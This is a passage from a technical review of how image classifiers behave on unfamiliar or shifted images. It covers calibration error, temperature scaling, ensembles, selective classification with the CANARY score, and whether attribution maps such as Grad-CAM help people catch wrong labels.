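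ImageNet-A is a set of "natural adversarial examples", unaltered photographs that ResNet-50 misclassifies. Hendrycks and colleagues ran candidate photographs through two ResNet-50s and discarded any photograph if the networks classified any of ten crops correctly, or if either network assigned the correct class more than 15% confidence. For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 photographs and kept 80. DenseNet-121, which wasn't used in the selection, classified about 2% of ImageNet-A correctly, while ordinary classifiers usually get over 90% on normal photographs of the same classes. One network labelled a candle "jack-o'-lantern" with 99.94% confidence, although the picture showed no pumpkin or carved face. Like ImageNet-O, the set can't be used to estimate how common such mistakes are.

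The ObjectNet dataset shows objects with randomised backgrounds, rotations and camera angles. Idowu and Almasoud made a similar change on a small scale when they turned a few pictures upside down. *ObjectNet*, the paper that introduced the dataset, reports that the performance of recognition systems fell by 40–45% relative to other benchmarks.

### Calibration error

A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the predictions it makes with a confidence of 0.80 are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $n$ predictions into $m$ bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin by its number of predictions $n_j$:

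$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{n_j}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}_j - \text{conf}_j\big|$$

Suppose a classifier labels 100 pictures. On 60 of them, its average confidence is 90% and it gets 51 right, which is 85%. On the other 40, its average confidence is 50% and it gets 24 right, which is 60%. The gaps are 5 and 10 percentage points, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10, or 7 percentage points. Across all 100 pictures, average confidence is 74% and accuracy is 75%, a gap of only 1 point, because the classifier is overconfident on the first group and underconfident on the second.

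ECE ignores the direction of the error, so it can't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. A classifier can also have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help separate correct answers from incorrect ones. For example, a classifier that is right 30% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.30 has an ECE of zero.

### How confidence and accuracy move apart

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the deep networks of the time were poorly calibrated, unlike those of a decade earlier. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran a large comparison of uncertainty methods on shifted data. Work from those years consistently reported that calibration gets worse as the shift grows. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that newer designs such as vision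 transformers were better calibrated than their predecessors and that their calibration worsened less under shift.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three established networks (ResNet-50, the vision transformer ViT-B/16 and Swin) with three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA). The newer networks were underconfident on ordinary photographs. ConvNeXt was more accurate than ViT-B/16 (86.2% against 81.8%) but had a higher ECE (9.4% against 3.8%).

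As the corruption in ImageNet-C became more severe, the older networks went from overconfident to extremely overconfident, while the expected calibration error (ECE) of the newer ones fell. On ImageNet-V2, a set of 10,000 photographs collected using the original ImageNet procedure, ECE also rose for the older networks, by 1.6 to 5.1 percentage points, and fell for the newer ones, by 2.2 to 3.7 points.

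Part of this improvement comes from initial underconfidence, which offsets the overconfidence that changed conditions add. Suppose a network starts with an accuracy of 86% and an average confidence of 77%, and fog lowers accuracy by 20 points but confidence by only 12. It ends at 66% and 65%, almost perfectly calibrated. A network with the same initial accuracy but a confidence of 90% would end 12 points overconfident after the same changes. But Hekler and colleagues also found that the difference between confidence and accuracy changed less in the newer networks, so the offset doesn't explain all of the improvement.

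Drawings can produce far larger calibration errors. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports an ECE above 55% for uncorrected networks on ImageNet-Sketch. Since confidence can't exceed 100%, an overconfident network with an error that large classifies fewer than 45% of the drawings correctly. The paper's proposed correction often brought the error below 15%.

### What temperature scaling and ensembles repair

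Guo and colleagues also popularised temperature scaling, a simple remedy that divides all logits by one constant, the temperature $T$, which the user fits on held-out ordinary photographs. The predicted label stays the same because the largest logit remains the largest. In the earlier formula for equal rivals, a temperature of 1.25 shrinks a logit lead of 10 to 8 and lowers the confidence from 0.96 to 0.75. A temperature of 0.8 stretches a lead of 7 to 8.75 and raises the confidence from 0.52 to 0.86.

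This works well on ordinary photographs, reducing ConvNeXt's ECE from 9.4% to 1.6% in tests by Hekler and colleagues. It works less well on corrupted photographs, as measurements in *TrustMix* (Ziomek, Osborne and Teh, 2026) show. The table gives ECE in percent on ordinary photographs and on ImageNet-C at the highest severity.

| Network | Correction | Ordinary | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | None | 5.8 | 2.8 |
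| | Temperature scaling | 3.4 | 10.1 |
| | TrustMix | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| ResNet-152 | None | 13.2 | 4.0 |
| | Temperature scaling | 3.5 | 18.3 |
| | TrustMix | 1.7 | 6.9 |

Temperature scaling made both networks better calibrated on the photographs it was fitted to but much worse calibrated on the corrupted ones, probably because both networks start out underconfident. The fitted temperature then raises every confidence, including those on corrupted pictures, where accuracy has fallen sharply. Hekler and colleagues saw the same with EVA, where temperature scaling raised ECE by 3.4 points at the highest severity. For their overconfident ResNet-50, scaling still helped under shift, though less on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet-V2.

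Both studies include ViT-B/16. Hekler and colleagues tested a version pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, which became less well calibrated as corruption increased. The version in the table was trained on ImageNet-1k and became better calibrated. The architecture is the same, so how a network was trained probably matters more here than its generation.

Under corruption, the typical probability that ViT-B/16 assigned to the correct class (a geometric mean) fell from 43% to 4%, so the 2.8% in the table also does not show that the network copes with corruption. These percentages are converted from the average negative logarithm of the probability, which Ziomek and colleagues report rose from 0.84 to 3.25.

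TrustMix blends the network's logits with a fixed fallback based on its average output. The fallback gets more weight the further an image's features lie from the training average, so the correction can differ between a clear photograph and a foggy one. TrustMix gave low errors on both clear and corrupted images for ViT-B/16, but for ResNet-152, applying no correction still worked better on corrupted images.

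An ensemble corrects confidence differently, by averaging predictions that may disagree. If three networks each give a different label 0.90, no label can average more than 0.37. Averaging doesn't help when the members make the same mistake, as on ImageNet-O. The ImageNet-A photographs were picked to fool ResNet-50, but DenseNet-121 also gets nearly all of them wrong, which suggests that shared mistakes are common there too.

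Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested ensembles on eight tasks, from medical scans to two small-vocabulary tasks built from ImageNet. Ensembles of three networks were better calibrated on shifted images than single networks, whichever other correction was used. Temperature scaling helped most under shift when they applied it to each member before averaging, but applying it after averaging gave better calibration on ordinary images in most tasks. A plausible reason is that averaging well-calibrated members leaves the ensemble slightly underconfident, which worsens calibration on ordinary images but offsets some of the overconfidence that appears under shift.

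For single networks, adding photographs from the Textures dataset to the calibration set before fitting the temperature improved calibration under shift in all eight tasks, even for mammograms, which look nothing like textures. The added photographs amounted to about 10% of the calibration set. However, they often made calibration worse on ordinary images, and for ensembles they often made it worse under shift too. None of these tasks uses the full 1,000 classes, so the size of the effect may differ for an ImageNet-1k classifier.

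### Accepting some predictions and abstaining on the rest

Many users need only to know which predictions to act on, not an exact probability. In selective classification, the system accepts a prediction if its score reaches a threshold and abstains otherwise, perhaps passing the picture to a person. If it accepts predictions for 700 of 1,000 pictures and 35 of those predictions are wrong, its coverage (the share of pictures accepted) is 70% and its risk (the error rate among accepted predictions) is 5%.

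AUROC can also measure how well the score ranks predictions, which is what matters here. The groups compared are now correct and wrong predictions, not those in the benchmark tests, so AUROC is the probability that a random correct prediction gets a higher score than a random wrong one. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) measured this for MSP with a ViT-B/16. AUROC was 87.8% on ordinary photographs, 82.7% on ImageNet-R and 68.4% on ImageNet-A. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A it was 55.4%, little better than chance, but the makers of that set chose its images to make ResNet-50s fail.

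Their main measure averages the risk over all levels of coverage and subtracts the lowest average that a classifier of the same accuracy could achieve. For example, if one of four predictions is wrong and has the lowest score, the risk is 0%, 0%, 0% and 25% as the system accepts one, two, three and four predictions, and the average is 6%. If the wrong prediction has the second-highest score, the risks are 0%, 50%, 33% and 25%, and the average is 27%. The excess in the second case is 21 points, due entirely to bad ordering.

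### The blind spot of MSP

Shin and Kim argue that MSP misses information because it reduces the whole feature vector to one number. For any given image, confidence changes fastest along one direction in feature space, the gradient. A small step at right angles to the gradient leaves confidence unchanged, to a first approximation. ViT-B/16 has 768 penultimate features, so there are 767 dimensions at right angles to the gradient in which small changes have almost no effect on MSP.

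This holds only for small changes to a given image, because the gradient points in a different direction at other images and a large step in any direction may change the confidence. Information is lost when the softmax and the maximum reduce the 1,000 logits to a single value. The final layer doesn't cause this loss, since 1,000 logits can hold all the information in 768 features.

The figure of 767 applies equally to any smooth score that returns a single number, including the one that Shin and Kim propose, so it is not a particular weakness of MSP. They conclude only that a signal must vary in directions that leave MSP unchanged if it is to add anything to MSP. Experiments are needed to show whether any such signal helps to find errors.

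### How CANARY works

The CANARY method adds a second check to MSP without retraining the network. It tests whether an image is typical of the class the network predicted, using only the directions in which the features vary little.

The preparation uses the training images that the network classifies correctly. CANARY computes their average feature vector $\mu$ and the 512 directions in which their features vary most, stored as the columns of a matrix $V$. For a new image with features $\phi(x)$, it subtracts everything that lies along those directions:

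$$r(x) = \big(I - VV^{\top}\big)\big(\phi(x) - \mu\big)$$

On ViT-B/16 the remainder $r(x)$ has 256 dimensions. If the network predicts "doormat", CANARY compares this remainder with those of the correctly classified doormat images in the training set and takes the distance to the 100th nearest. A large distance means the image is unusual for a doormat.

Distances and confidences have different scales, so CANARY converts both to ranks among correctly classified validation images. Let $s_r$ be the share of those images that lie further from their class than the new image does, and $s_m$ the share that the new image equals or beats on confidence. The final score is

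$$S = w \ln s_m + (1-w) \ln s_r$$

The weight $w$ comes only from ordinary validation images. It is 0.95 for ViT-B/16, so MSP dominates, and 0.70 for EfficientNet-B4, a convolutional network with a weaker MSP. For example, two images could have the same confidence rank of 0.40, with one typical of its class ($s_r = 0.60$) and the other very untypical ($s_r = 0.02$). With the logarithm undone, their scores would be 0.41 and 0.34 on ViT-B/16, and 0.45 and 0.16 on EfficientNet-B4.

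Shin and Kim removed the main directions because these mostly separate the classes, which MSP already reflects. Their checks suggest that this step matters little. With Swin-B, a transformer on which CANARY gains a lot, removing 512 directions instead of none changed AUROC by less than 0.1 percentage points. Comparing an image with its predicted class, instead of with all training images, mattered more. On ImageNet-A, comparing with the predicted class helped every network, while comparing with all training images helped less and made ViT-B/16 worse.

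### How large the gains are

Shin and Kim tested five networks under 77 conditions each: 15 corruptions at five severities, plus ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. CANARY matched or improved on MSP in 382 of the 385 cases by excess risk, and in 379 by AUROC. At worst, its AUROC was 0.02 percentage points below that of MSP. The table gives the average AUROC in percent over the 77 conditions, then the gain in percentage points on three of the natural test sets. The 385 cases do not include ObjectNet, which was tested separately.

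| Network | MSP | CANARY | Gain on ImageNet-A | Gain on ImageNet-R | Gain on ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 85.37 | 85.45 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-50 | 83.89 | 84.01 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 85.31 | 85.76 | 1.35 | 1.46 | 0.77 |
| Swin-B | 82.98 | 83.77 | 1.13 | 1.91 | 1.46 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 83.18 | 84.06 | 1.56 | 2.80 | 1.74 |

The number of cases that improve is much more impressive than the size of the gains. For ViT-B/16, the average improvement is 0.08 points, which means that adding CANARY to MSP puts about 8 more of every 10,000 pairs of a correct and a wrong prediction in the right order. For EfficientNet-B4, the figure is 88. The 385 cases are also far from independent, since 375 of them use corrupted copies of the same validation photographs. Still, adding CANARY almost never makes the ordering worse. It takes about 50 microseconds per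 picture.

The gains tend to be largest where MSP is weakest. For example, of two versions of ViT-B/16 with the same pre-training but different fine-tuning, the one where MSP performed better gained 0.08 points on average, and the other gained 0.42.

On ImageNet-R, a detector called fDBD had a higher AUROC than CANARY on all five networks (85.6% against 82.9% for ViT-B/16). fDBD measures how far an image lies from the classifier's decision boundaries. It did worse than plain MSP on most corruptions. A user who knew the images would be drawings could do better with fDBD than with CANARY, but few users know this in advance. CANARY also can't catch an error when the image looks fully typical of the wrong class.

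### Rejecting unusual images and rejecting errors

An OOD detector can be a poor tool for selective classification, because a classifier may label many unusual pictures correctly. If a classifier gets 600 of 1,000 drawings right, a detector that rejects every drawing avoids 400 errors but also discards 600 correct answers.

The goals of rejecting unknown objects and rejecting wrong labels conflict even when the OOD detector is perfect. A set of ten pictures might contain six known objects with correct labels, two known objects with wrong labels and two unknown objects. A perfect OOD detector accepts all eight known objects, so a quarter of the accepted labels are wrong. A perfect selective classifier accepts only the six pictures with correct labels, but an OOD benchmark would count its rejection of the other two known objects as errors.

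Xia and Bouganis (2024), in *Augmenting the Softmax with Additional Confidence Scores for Improved Selective Classification*, found this conflict in practice. They tested a ResNet-50 with 200 ImageNet classes and used plants from iNaturalist as the unknown objects. The logit-based energy score of Liu and colleagues separated known from unknown objects better than MSP did, because it gave misclassified known objects scores closer to those of correctly classified ones. It was no better than MSP at separating unknown objects from correct predictions, so it was worse for selective classification.

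Shin and Kim's results show that a good detector of unseen objects can be poor at separating a classifier's correct predictions from its wrong ones. Mahalanobis++ was the best detector of unseen objects for EVA02-L on several benchmarks, but when it was used to rank ViT-B/16's correct predictions above its wrong ones, its average AUROC was only 45.6%, which is worse than guessing. On ConvNeXt-B it reached 80.2%, 5 points below MSP.

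Xia and Bouganis's method, SIRC, is a compromise in which a feature-based score strongly affects the result only when it is unusually low. SIRC multiplies the classifier's doubt, $1 - \text{MSP}$, by a factor that depends on the feature-based score. With the default settings, the factor is 1.05 for an image with an average feature-based score and 8.4 for one whose score is five standard deviations below average. At the higher factor, an image with a confidence of 0.95 has its doubt raised from 0.05 to 0.42. In Shin and Kim's tests, which contained no unknown objects, the better of two SIRC variants matched or beat MSP's AUROC in 215 of 385 cases.

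In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the same severe corruptions to ImageNet photographs and to the unfamiliar test images, because conditions such as fog affect a camera's view of known and unknown objects alike. Detectors that rely on statistics of the training data fell to an AUROC of around 50%. At that level, a threshold strict enough to reject most unknown objects also rejects most known ones, including those the classifier still gets right.

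Their own detector, DART, updates its reference as new pictures arrive. It starts by using MSP to split a batch into probably known and probably unknown objects, then averages the features of each group and scores every picture by which average is closer. It updates both averages with each new batch, so they adjust as the weather changes. DART raised AUROC under corruption by at least 9 percentage points over earlier detectors. However, it needs a steady stream of pictures taken under similar conditions, and in the main tests half of every batch showed unknown objects, probably a much larger share than most cameras would capture.

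## Comparisons of attribution maps on familiar and unfamiliar images, and what viewers make of them

When a classifier is as confident about an unfamiliar image as about a familiar one, a person can still check the attribution map for signs that something is wrong. Some of what the map shows results directly from how the attribution method computes it.

### What a high score does to the map

Integrated Gradients attributions always add up to the score difference from the baseline, and Grad-CAM follows a similar rule in networks such as ResNet-50, which average their feature maps before the final layer. If $w_{kc}$ is that layer's weight of feature $k$ for class $c$, $b_c$ the constant it adds and $Z$ the number of grid cells, the logit is

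$$z_c = b_c + \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} M_c(i,j), \qquad M_c(i,j) = \sum_k w_{kc}\,A^k_{ij}$$

Here $M_c$ is the Grad-CAM map before the ReLU step, up to a constant factor. Its average over the grid is exactly the logit minus the constant term. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) concludes from this identity that the map is not an independent check on the score, because it only shows how the same evidence is distributed across the image.

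If a class's logit exceeds its constant, the average over its map is above zero, so at least one cell must be above zero and the map highlights some region, whatever the picture shows. In the earlier invented example, the "doormat" weights were 2 for threads and 1 for a rectangular outline, and both a real doormat and the linen got a logit of 10. Suppose the feature maps have 2 by 2 cells and the constant is zero. The real doormat lies in the bottom half of its photograph, where each cell has 8 for threads and 4 for outline and so contributes 20. The linen fills its photograph, and each of the four cells has 5 for threads and so contributes 10.

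The table adds two pictures with weak overall support for "doormat". In the top half of the last one, another feature counts against the class. The final column describes the map after the software sets negative values to zero and divides by the maximum.

| Picture | Each top cell | Each bottom cell | Logit | Map on the screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doormat on a floor | 0 | 20 | 10 | Bottom half bright |
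| Linen close-up | 10 | 10 | 10 | Bright everywhere |
| Faint threads in the bottom half | 0 | 2 | 1 | Bottom half bright |
| Threads below, contrary evidence above | −18 | 20 | 1 | Bottom half bright |

Three of the four maps look identical, although the logit is 10 for one of the pictures and 1 for the other two. The linen's map looks different because it is evenly bright, but the map for a close-up of a real doormat would be evenly bright too.

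The rule applies to the logit, not the confidence. If "doormat" has a logit of −1 and every other class has −11, the confidence is 0.96, but the map's average cell value is negative and the map may be entirely dark. The identity does not hold for ViT-B/16, which has no such averaging step before its final layer.

A map for one class also does not show why the classifier ranked that class above the others. *CASE* (2025) gives an example where the Grad-CAM maps for the two highest-ranked labels are nearly identical. Subtracting the second map from the first would break down the difference between the two logits by image region, apart from the constants, but the usual display shows only the map for the top-ranked class.

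The experiments below test different, easily confused properties of an attribution map. A map is faithful if it reflects what the classifier computed, and it looks sensible if it highlights what a person would consider relevant. It works as a warning if people or programs catch more wrong labels with it than without it.

### Maps that partly ignore the classifier

A map can't be faithful if it stays the same when the network changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested maps by erasing what a network had learned in training. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, with random numbers in 17 stages, from the output back to the first layer. After each stage they redrew the map for the same picture and compared it with the original map.

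The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when parts of the network were randomized, as they should. The Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps did not change, however much of the network was random. Guided Backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps.

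In the Integrated Gradients maps for a photograph of a junco, a small songbird, the bird's shape was still visible after several blocks of the network had been randomized, but the signs of the attributions were scrambled. The correlation between the old and new pixel rankings fell to zero almost immediately when the comparison took signs into account, but not when it ignored them. The shape probably remained visible because the method's formula includes the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$. With a black baseline, this factor is the picture itself, so the picture appears in the map even if the gradient is random.

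In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels that had no relation to what the pictures showed. The networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels. Their gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps differed substantially from those of properly trained networks. In the Integrated Gradients maps, the handwritten digits from the test pictures remained recognisable, and an analyst could have mistaken the maps for legitimate explanations.

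Some maps also closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp transitions in a picture without using a network. Adebayo and colleagues explain this with a network that has a single layer of 3 by 3 filters, followed by ReLUs and a sum. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby ReLUs are on. In an even area, the same ones are on everywhere, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, a different set is on, so the gradient changes and the edge stands out in the map.

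A map that mostly follows edges will outline a fish against plain water whether or not the species is one of the classifier's labels, so the map would look sensible in either case. On woven linen, it would trace the threads.

Passing these tests is only a minimum requirement. Grad-CAM depends on the network's weights, but the 2 by 2 example shows that it can still produce the same map for a wrong label as for a correct one.

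### The same clothing pictures in two networks

The 2020 study by Adebayo and colleagues tested whether a map looks different when the network is unsuited to the picture. For 190 pictures from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing, they compared maps from a network trained on that dataset with maps from a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. They used 15 attribution methods, not including Grad-CAM.

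The comparison uses two measures of agreement. Structural similarity compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, and is 1 for identical maps. Rank correlation compares the order of the pixels from least to most important, and is 1 for the same order and 0 for unrelated orders. The table gives the results for seven of the methods. LIME estimates the importance of regions from the network's responses to partly hidden copies of the picture. VarGrad maps how much the gradient varies when noise is added. PatternNet is designed to trace only the part of the input that carries the signal.

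| Method | Structural similarity | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| VarGrad | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| PatternNet | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Plain gradient | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| LIME | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.46 | −0.01 |

With most methods, the two networks produced maps that looked fairly similar but ranked the pixels in unrelated orders. Viewers see the overall pattern, not the ranking, so they cannot tell from the ImageNet network's map that the network was not trained on this kind of picture. The study does not report how much of each method's similarity comes from the picture itself. High similarity is unsurprising for Guided Backpropagation, whose maps barely depend on the network's upper layers. For Integrated Gradients, part of the 0.67 similarity score comes from the black background of the clothing pictures, which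 gets zero attribution with any network because the study used a black baseline.

The figures would be easier to interpret if we knew how similar the maps from two suitable networks are. Adebayo and colleagues found a structural similarity of almost zero between random noise and maps from another of their experiments, so 0.57 is far above the level of noise. But if two networks trained on Fashion-MNIST reached only 0.60, the unsuitable network would be almost impossible to spot. If they reached 0.95, a careful viewer might notice the difference.

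The experiment also compares two networks on the same picture, whereas someone who uses an ImageNet classifier has one network and many pictures. For that user, it is more relevant to compare one network's maps for familiar and unfamiliar pictures. This comparison needs a baseline too, because even two photographs of dogs produce different maps when the dogs are in different places. If the map for the linen overlaps with the map for a dog by 30%, we can't interpret that figure without knowing how much the maps for two dogs overlap.

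Fashion-MNIST is also an unusual source of unfamiliar images, because its small grey pictures of garments on black backgrounds look much less like ImageNet photographs than do close-ups of cloth or photographs of fish species that have no ImageNet label.

In another experiment in the same study, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network to distinguish birds from dogs, with 10% of the training labels flipped. For the mislabelled pictures, they compared this network's attribution maps with those from a network that had learned the correct labels. Their structural similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method. The maps therefore looked much the same whether the network had learned to call a picture a bird or a dog.

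### Insertion and deletion scores on unfamiliar images

Gupta, Prasad and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts*, report that attribution maps become much less faithful on unfamiliar images. They measured insertion and deletion scores for a classifier for CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species, on familiar birds and three other sets: photographs from NABirds, a larger bird collection; CUB photographs with noise and geometric changes; and objects from 50 non-animal classes of CIFAR-100.

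The table shows two of the existing methods tested. HSIC attribution measures the statistical dependence between parts of the image and the classifier's output. Subset selection starts from an HSIC map and builds a small set of regions, adding the one that contributes most at each step. Higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better.

| Test images | HSIC insertion | HSIC deletion | Subset insertion | Subset deletion |
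|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB birds (familiar) | 0.684 | 0.065 | 0.725 | 0.027 |
| NABirds | 0.372 | 0.034 | 0.523 | 0.017 |
| Altered CUB birds | 0.142 | 0.025 | 0.368 | 0.018 |
| CIFAR-100 objects | 0.105 | 0.045 | 0.311 | 0.026 |

Gupta and colleagues describe drops of up to 40% in the two scores, but in their results for CIFAR-100 objects, the insertion score fell by 85% for HSIC and by 57% for subset selection.

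But the deletion scores also fell, which counts as an improvement. A worse map should lower the insertion score and raise the deletion score, but a lower starting confidence can lower both. If every point on the two probability curves shrinks by the same factor, both scores shrink by that factor too, even though the map is just as good.

For HSIC on NABirds, the insertion and deletion scores fall by roughly the same factor, to 54% and 53% of their values on familiar birds. Lower probability alone could explain this, with no loss in the quality of the map. On altered CUB birds the scores fall to 21% and 38%, and on CIFAR-100 objects to 15% and 69%, so a single factor does not fit either dataset.

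Something else must have changed on those two sets. The maps may be worse, or the evidence for a wrong label may be spread more thinly over the picture. In the second case, even with the best map, many regions would have to be restored before the probability rose.

Gupta and colleagues' new method favours regions where the network's output is stable when its weights are slightly disturbed. When the picture was divided as in the subset columns, the method raised the insertion score on CIFAR-100 objects from 0.311 to 0.349. It reached 0.737 on familiar birds, so most of the gap between the two sets of images remained, as we would expect if low class probability causes much of it. In a second test, with an object detector, the method improved insertion but often worsened deletion.

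A random map would be a better control, because a drop in class probability affects its scores too. Suppose a real map has an insertion score of 0.60 on familiar images and a random map has 0.40. If the scores on unfamiliar images are 0.30 and 0.20, both have halved and the real map's score is still 1.5 times the random map's. If they are 0.22 and 0.20, the real map has lost nearly all its advantage. Gupta and colleagues give no scores for random maps, so we can't tell which case applies.

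Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, show how much this control can change the conclusion. They tested text classifiers, and one of their measures was how far the predicted probability falls when the highlighted words are hidden. In many cases faithfulness scores were higher on unfamiliar text, although they had expected them to be lower. The table gives the results for one attribution method, DeepLift, on a classifier trained to label Yelp reviews as positive or negative.

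| Test text | DeepLift | Random words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (familiar) | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| IMDB film reviews | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

DeepLift's advantage over random words did not change. The classifier had only become more sensitive to the removal of any words, so Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend always reporting a random baseline.

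For images, *BarkNet-Lite* (2026) includes a random-map baseline in its test of a classifier that identifies tree species from photographs of bark. Over 200 familiar photographs, Grad-CAM had an insertion score of 0.476, and the random map scored 0.354, about three quarters as much. Their deletion scores were 0.298 and 0.342, respectively. The small gap may partly reflect the subject, since the evidence for a species is spread over the whole trunk, much as the evidence for "doormat" is spread over the linen. A further weakness of all these scores is that pictures with hidden parts are themselves unfamiliar to the classifier.

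### Whether a sensible map means a correct label

To test whether attribution maps can warn of wrong labels, a program can score how sensible each map looks and check whether the maps for wrong labels score lower. Chapagai and colleagues did this for chest X-rays. They trained a DenseNet-121 and a ViT-B/16 on images from one American hospital, then tested them on images from that hospital, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. This is covariate shift, because the medical findings to be detected are the same at every hospital.

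One measure of how sensible a map looks is the share of the attribution inside the chest divided by the share of the picture that the chest occupies. A map with 75% of its attribution on a chest that fills half the picture scores 1.5, and an evenly spread map scores 1. For DenseNet-121's positive findings, the median score was between 1.55 and 1.67 at all sites, for both correct and wrong findings.

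Each network made 303,768 decisions. Between 47% and 66% of the positive findings were wrong, depending on the network and the site, so there were many errors to detect. At the training hospital, the AUROC for ranking correct positive findings above wrong ones was 48.4% with DenseNet-121's Grad-CAM maps and 52.4% with ViT-B/16's maps, both close to chance. Ranking by the network's confidence gave 64.6% and 66.0%. In Hanoi, DenseNet-121's maps were somewhat informative, at 61.8%, but its confidence was still better, at 68.5%.

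A map could still be useful if it helped catch errors that confidence missed, so Chapagai and colleagues fitted a detector at the training hospital with and without the map measure. Their results rule out an improvement of more than 1.1 percentage points in AUROC at any site. In Hanoi, adding the map measure made the detector for DenseNet-121 worse by 2.3 points. The detector had learned from the training hospital's data, where maps concentrated on the chest were slightly more common with wrong findings, but in Hanoi such maps were more common with correct ones.

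Chapagai and colleagues' explanation also applies to the linen. A confident false alarm arises from strong evidence for the finding, and that evidence lies in the chest, just as it does when the finding is real. Similarly, if the classifier mistakes a fish for an electric ray, the map would probably centre on the fish. Viewers can't check a close-up of a texture this way, because it has no object that the map should highlight.

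The change of hospital affected DenseNet-121's maps, which were less concentrated on the chest at Stanford for five of the six findings with enough data. Statistics over many maps might therefore reveal that a classifier is receiving a new kind of image, even though a single map is little help in judging whether its label is correct. The study measured only where the attribution lies, and another property of the maps might be more informative. It also did not test how radiologists would use the maps.

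### How people judged a classifier on unseen breeds

Adebayo and colleagues ran a study with 54 participants, using a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on ten dog breeds. The participants came from a university mailing list, and more than 80% reported experience with machine learning. They played the role of quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of four dogs at a time, each with the predicted breed and an attribution map, and rated whether the model was ready for sale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

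In one condition, the model was sound but the photographs showed breeds outside its ten classes, so every label was wrong. Participants did not recommend the model, mainly citing its incorrect labels rather than the maps. Their ratings did not differ significantly among gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients maps.

The study had no condition without maps, so this result does not show that the maps were useless. Participants had also read a short guide to the ten breeds, so they were well placed to see that the labels were wrong without help from the maps. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that people might rely more on maps in a task where they have no expertise.

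The maps did affect ratings in other conditions. In one, the researchers trained the model on images that showed each breed against its own background, such as snow for the Great Pyrenees, so that the model learned to rely on the background. The table gives the average ratings for this model and a normal one.

| Maps shown | Normal model | Model that relies on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
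| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

Participants clearly preferred the normal model when shown gradient or SmoothGrad maps, but rated the faulty model slightly higher when shown Integrated Gradients maps. The choice of method changed their opinion of the normal model by about one point on a five-point scale.

Maps seem to be most helpful when the classifier relies on the wrong part of an image, such as the background. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024), a review of 68 user studies, also found the most consistent benefits when the task was to find such biases. Müller describes a 2022 follow-up by Adebayo and colleagues, in which maps led to more realistic judgements of models that relied on spurious cues but not of models that were given unfamiliar images. Participants again mostly ignored the maps and went by the labels.

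### Other evidence on whether maps help people catch errors

Of the studies in Müller's review, 47 compared people who saw maps with people who didn't. In at least one condition or measure, about 55% of these studies reported a benefit, 30% a disadvantage and 70% no effect. The figures add up to more than 100% because one study can have several outcomes. They don't measure the size of the effects, so they can't establish whether maps help on balance.

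The results depended strongly on the task. People judging the classifier often did better with maps, especially when its prediction was wrong. Maps rarely helped people classify the picture themselves, and any benefit came from cases where the classifier's prediction was correct. This second task is closer to the situation of a user deciding whether to believe a confident label.

Maps also did little to explain why a classifier confuses two similar classes. In an experiment by Colin and colleagues (2022), cited by Müller, participants tried to learn which of two similar fox species a classifier would choose. Maps did not help, presumably because they looked almost the same for correct and incorrect predictions. This matches the example of the two highest-ranked labels in *CASE*. The result also suggests that maps would help little with close relatives of known classes, which are among the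 hardest unfamiliar images for detectors to reject.

A misleading map can be worse than none. In an experiment described in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), participants learned to predict a classifier's decisions with attribution maps, with no maps, or with maps of whatever stands out visually in the picture, computed without the classifier. The third group predicted the decisions less well than the group that saw no maps. This suggests caution with methods that mostly reproduce the edges in a picture, although the experiment did not test this directly.

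Maps can also make people trust a wrong label. According to Müller, people tend to infer that a prediction is correct when the map highlights an informative area, and several studies found that maps increased agreement with the classifier without making people more accurate. Cau and colleagues (2023) found that participants shown maps agreed more often with uncertain predictions and less often with confident ones. On unfamiliar images, this would make people less likely to heed low confidence, which is a rough sign that something may be wrong and one of the few useful signals they have.

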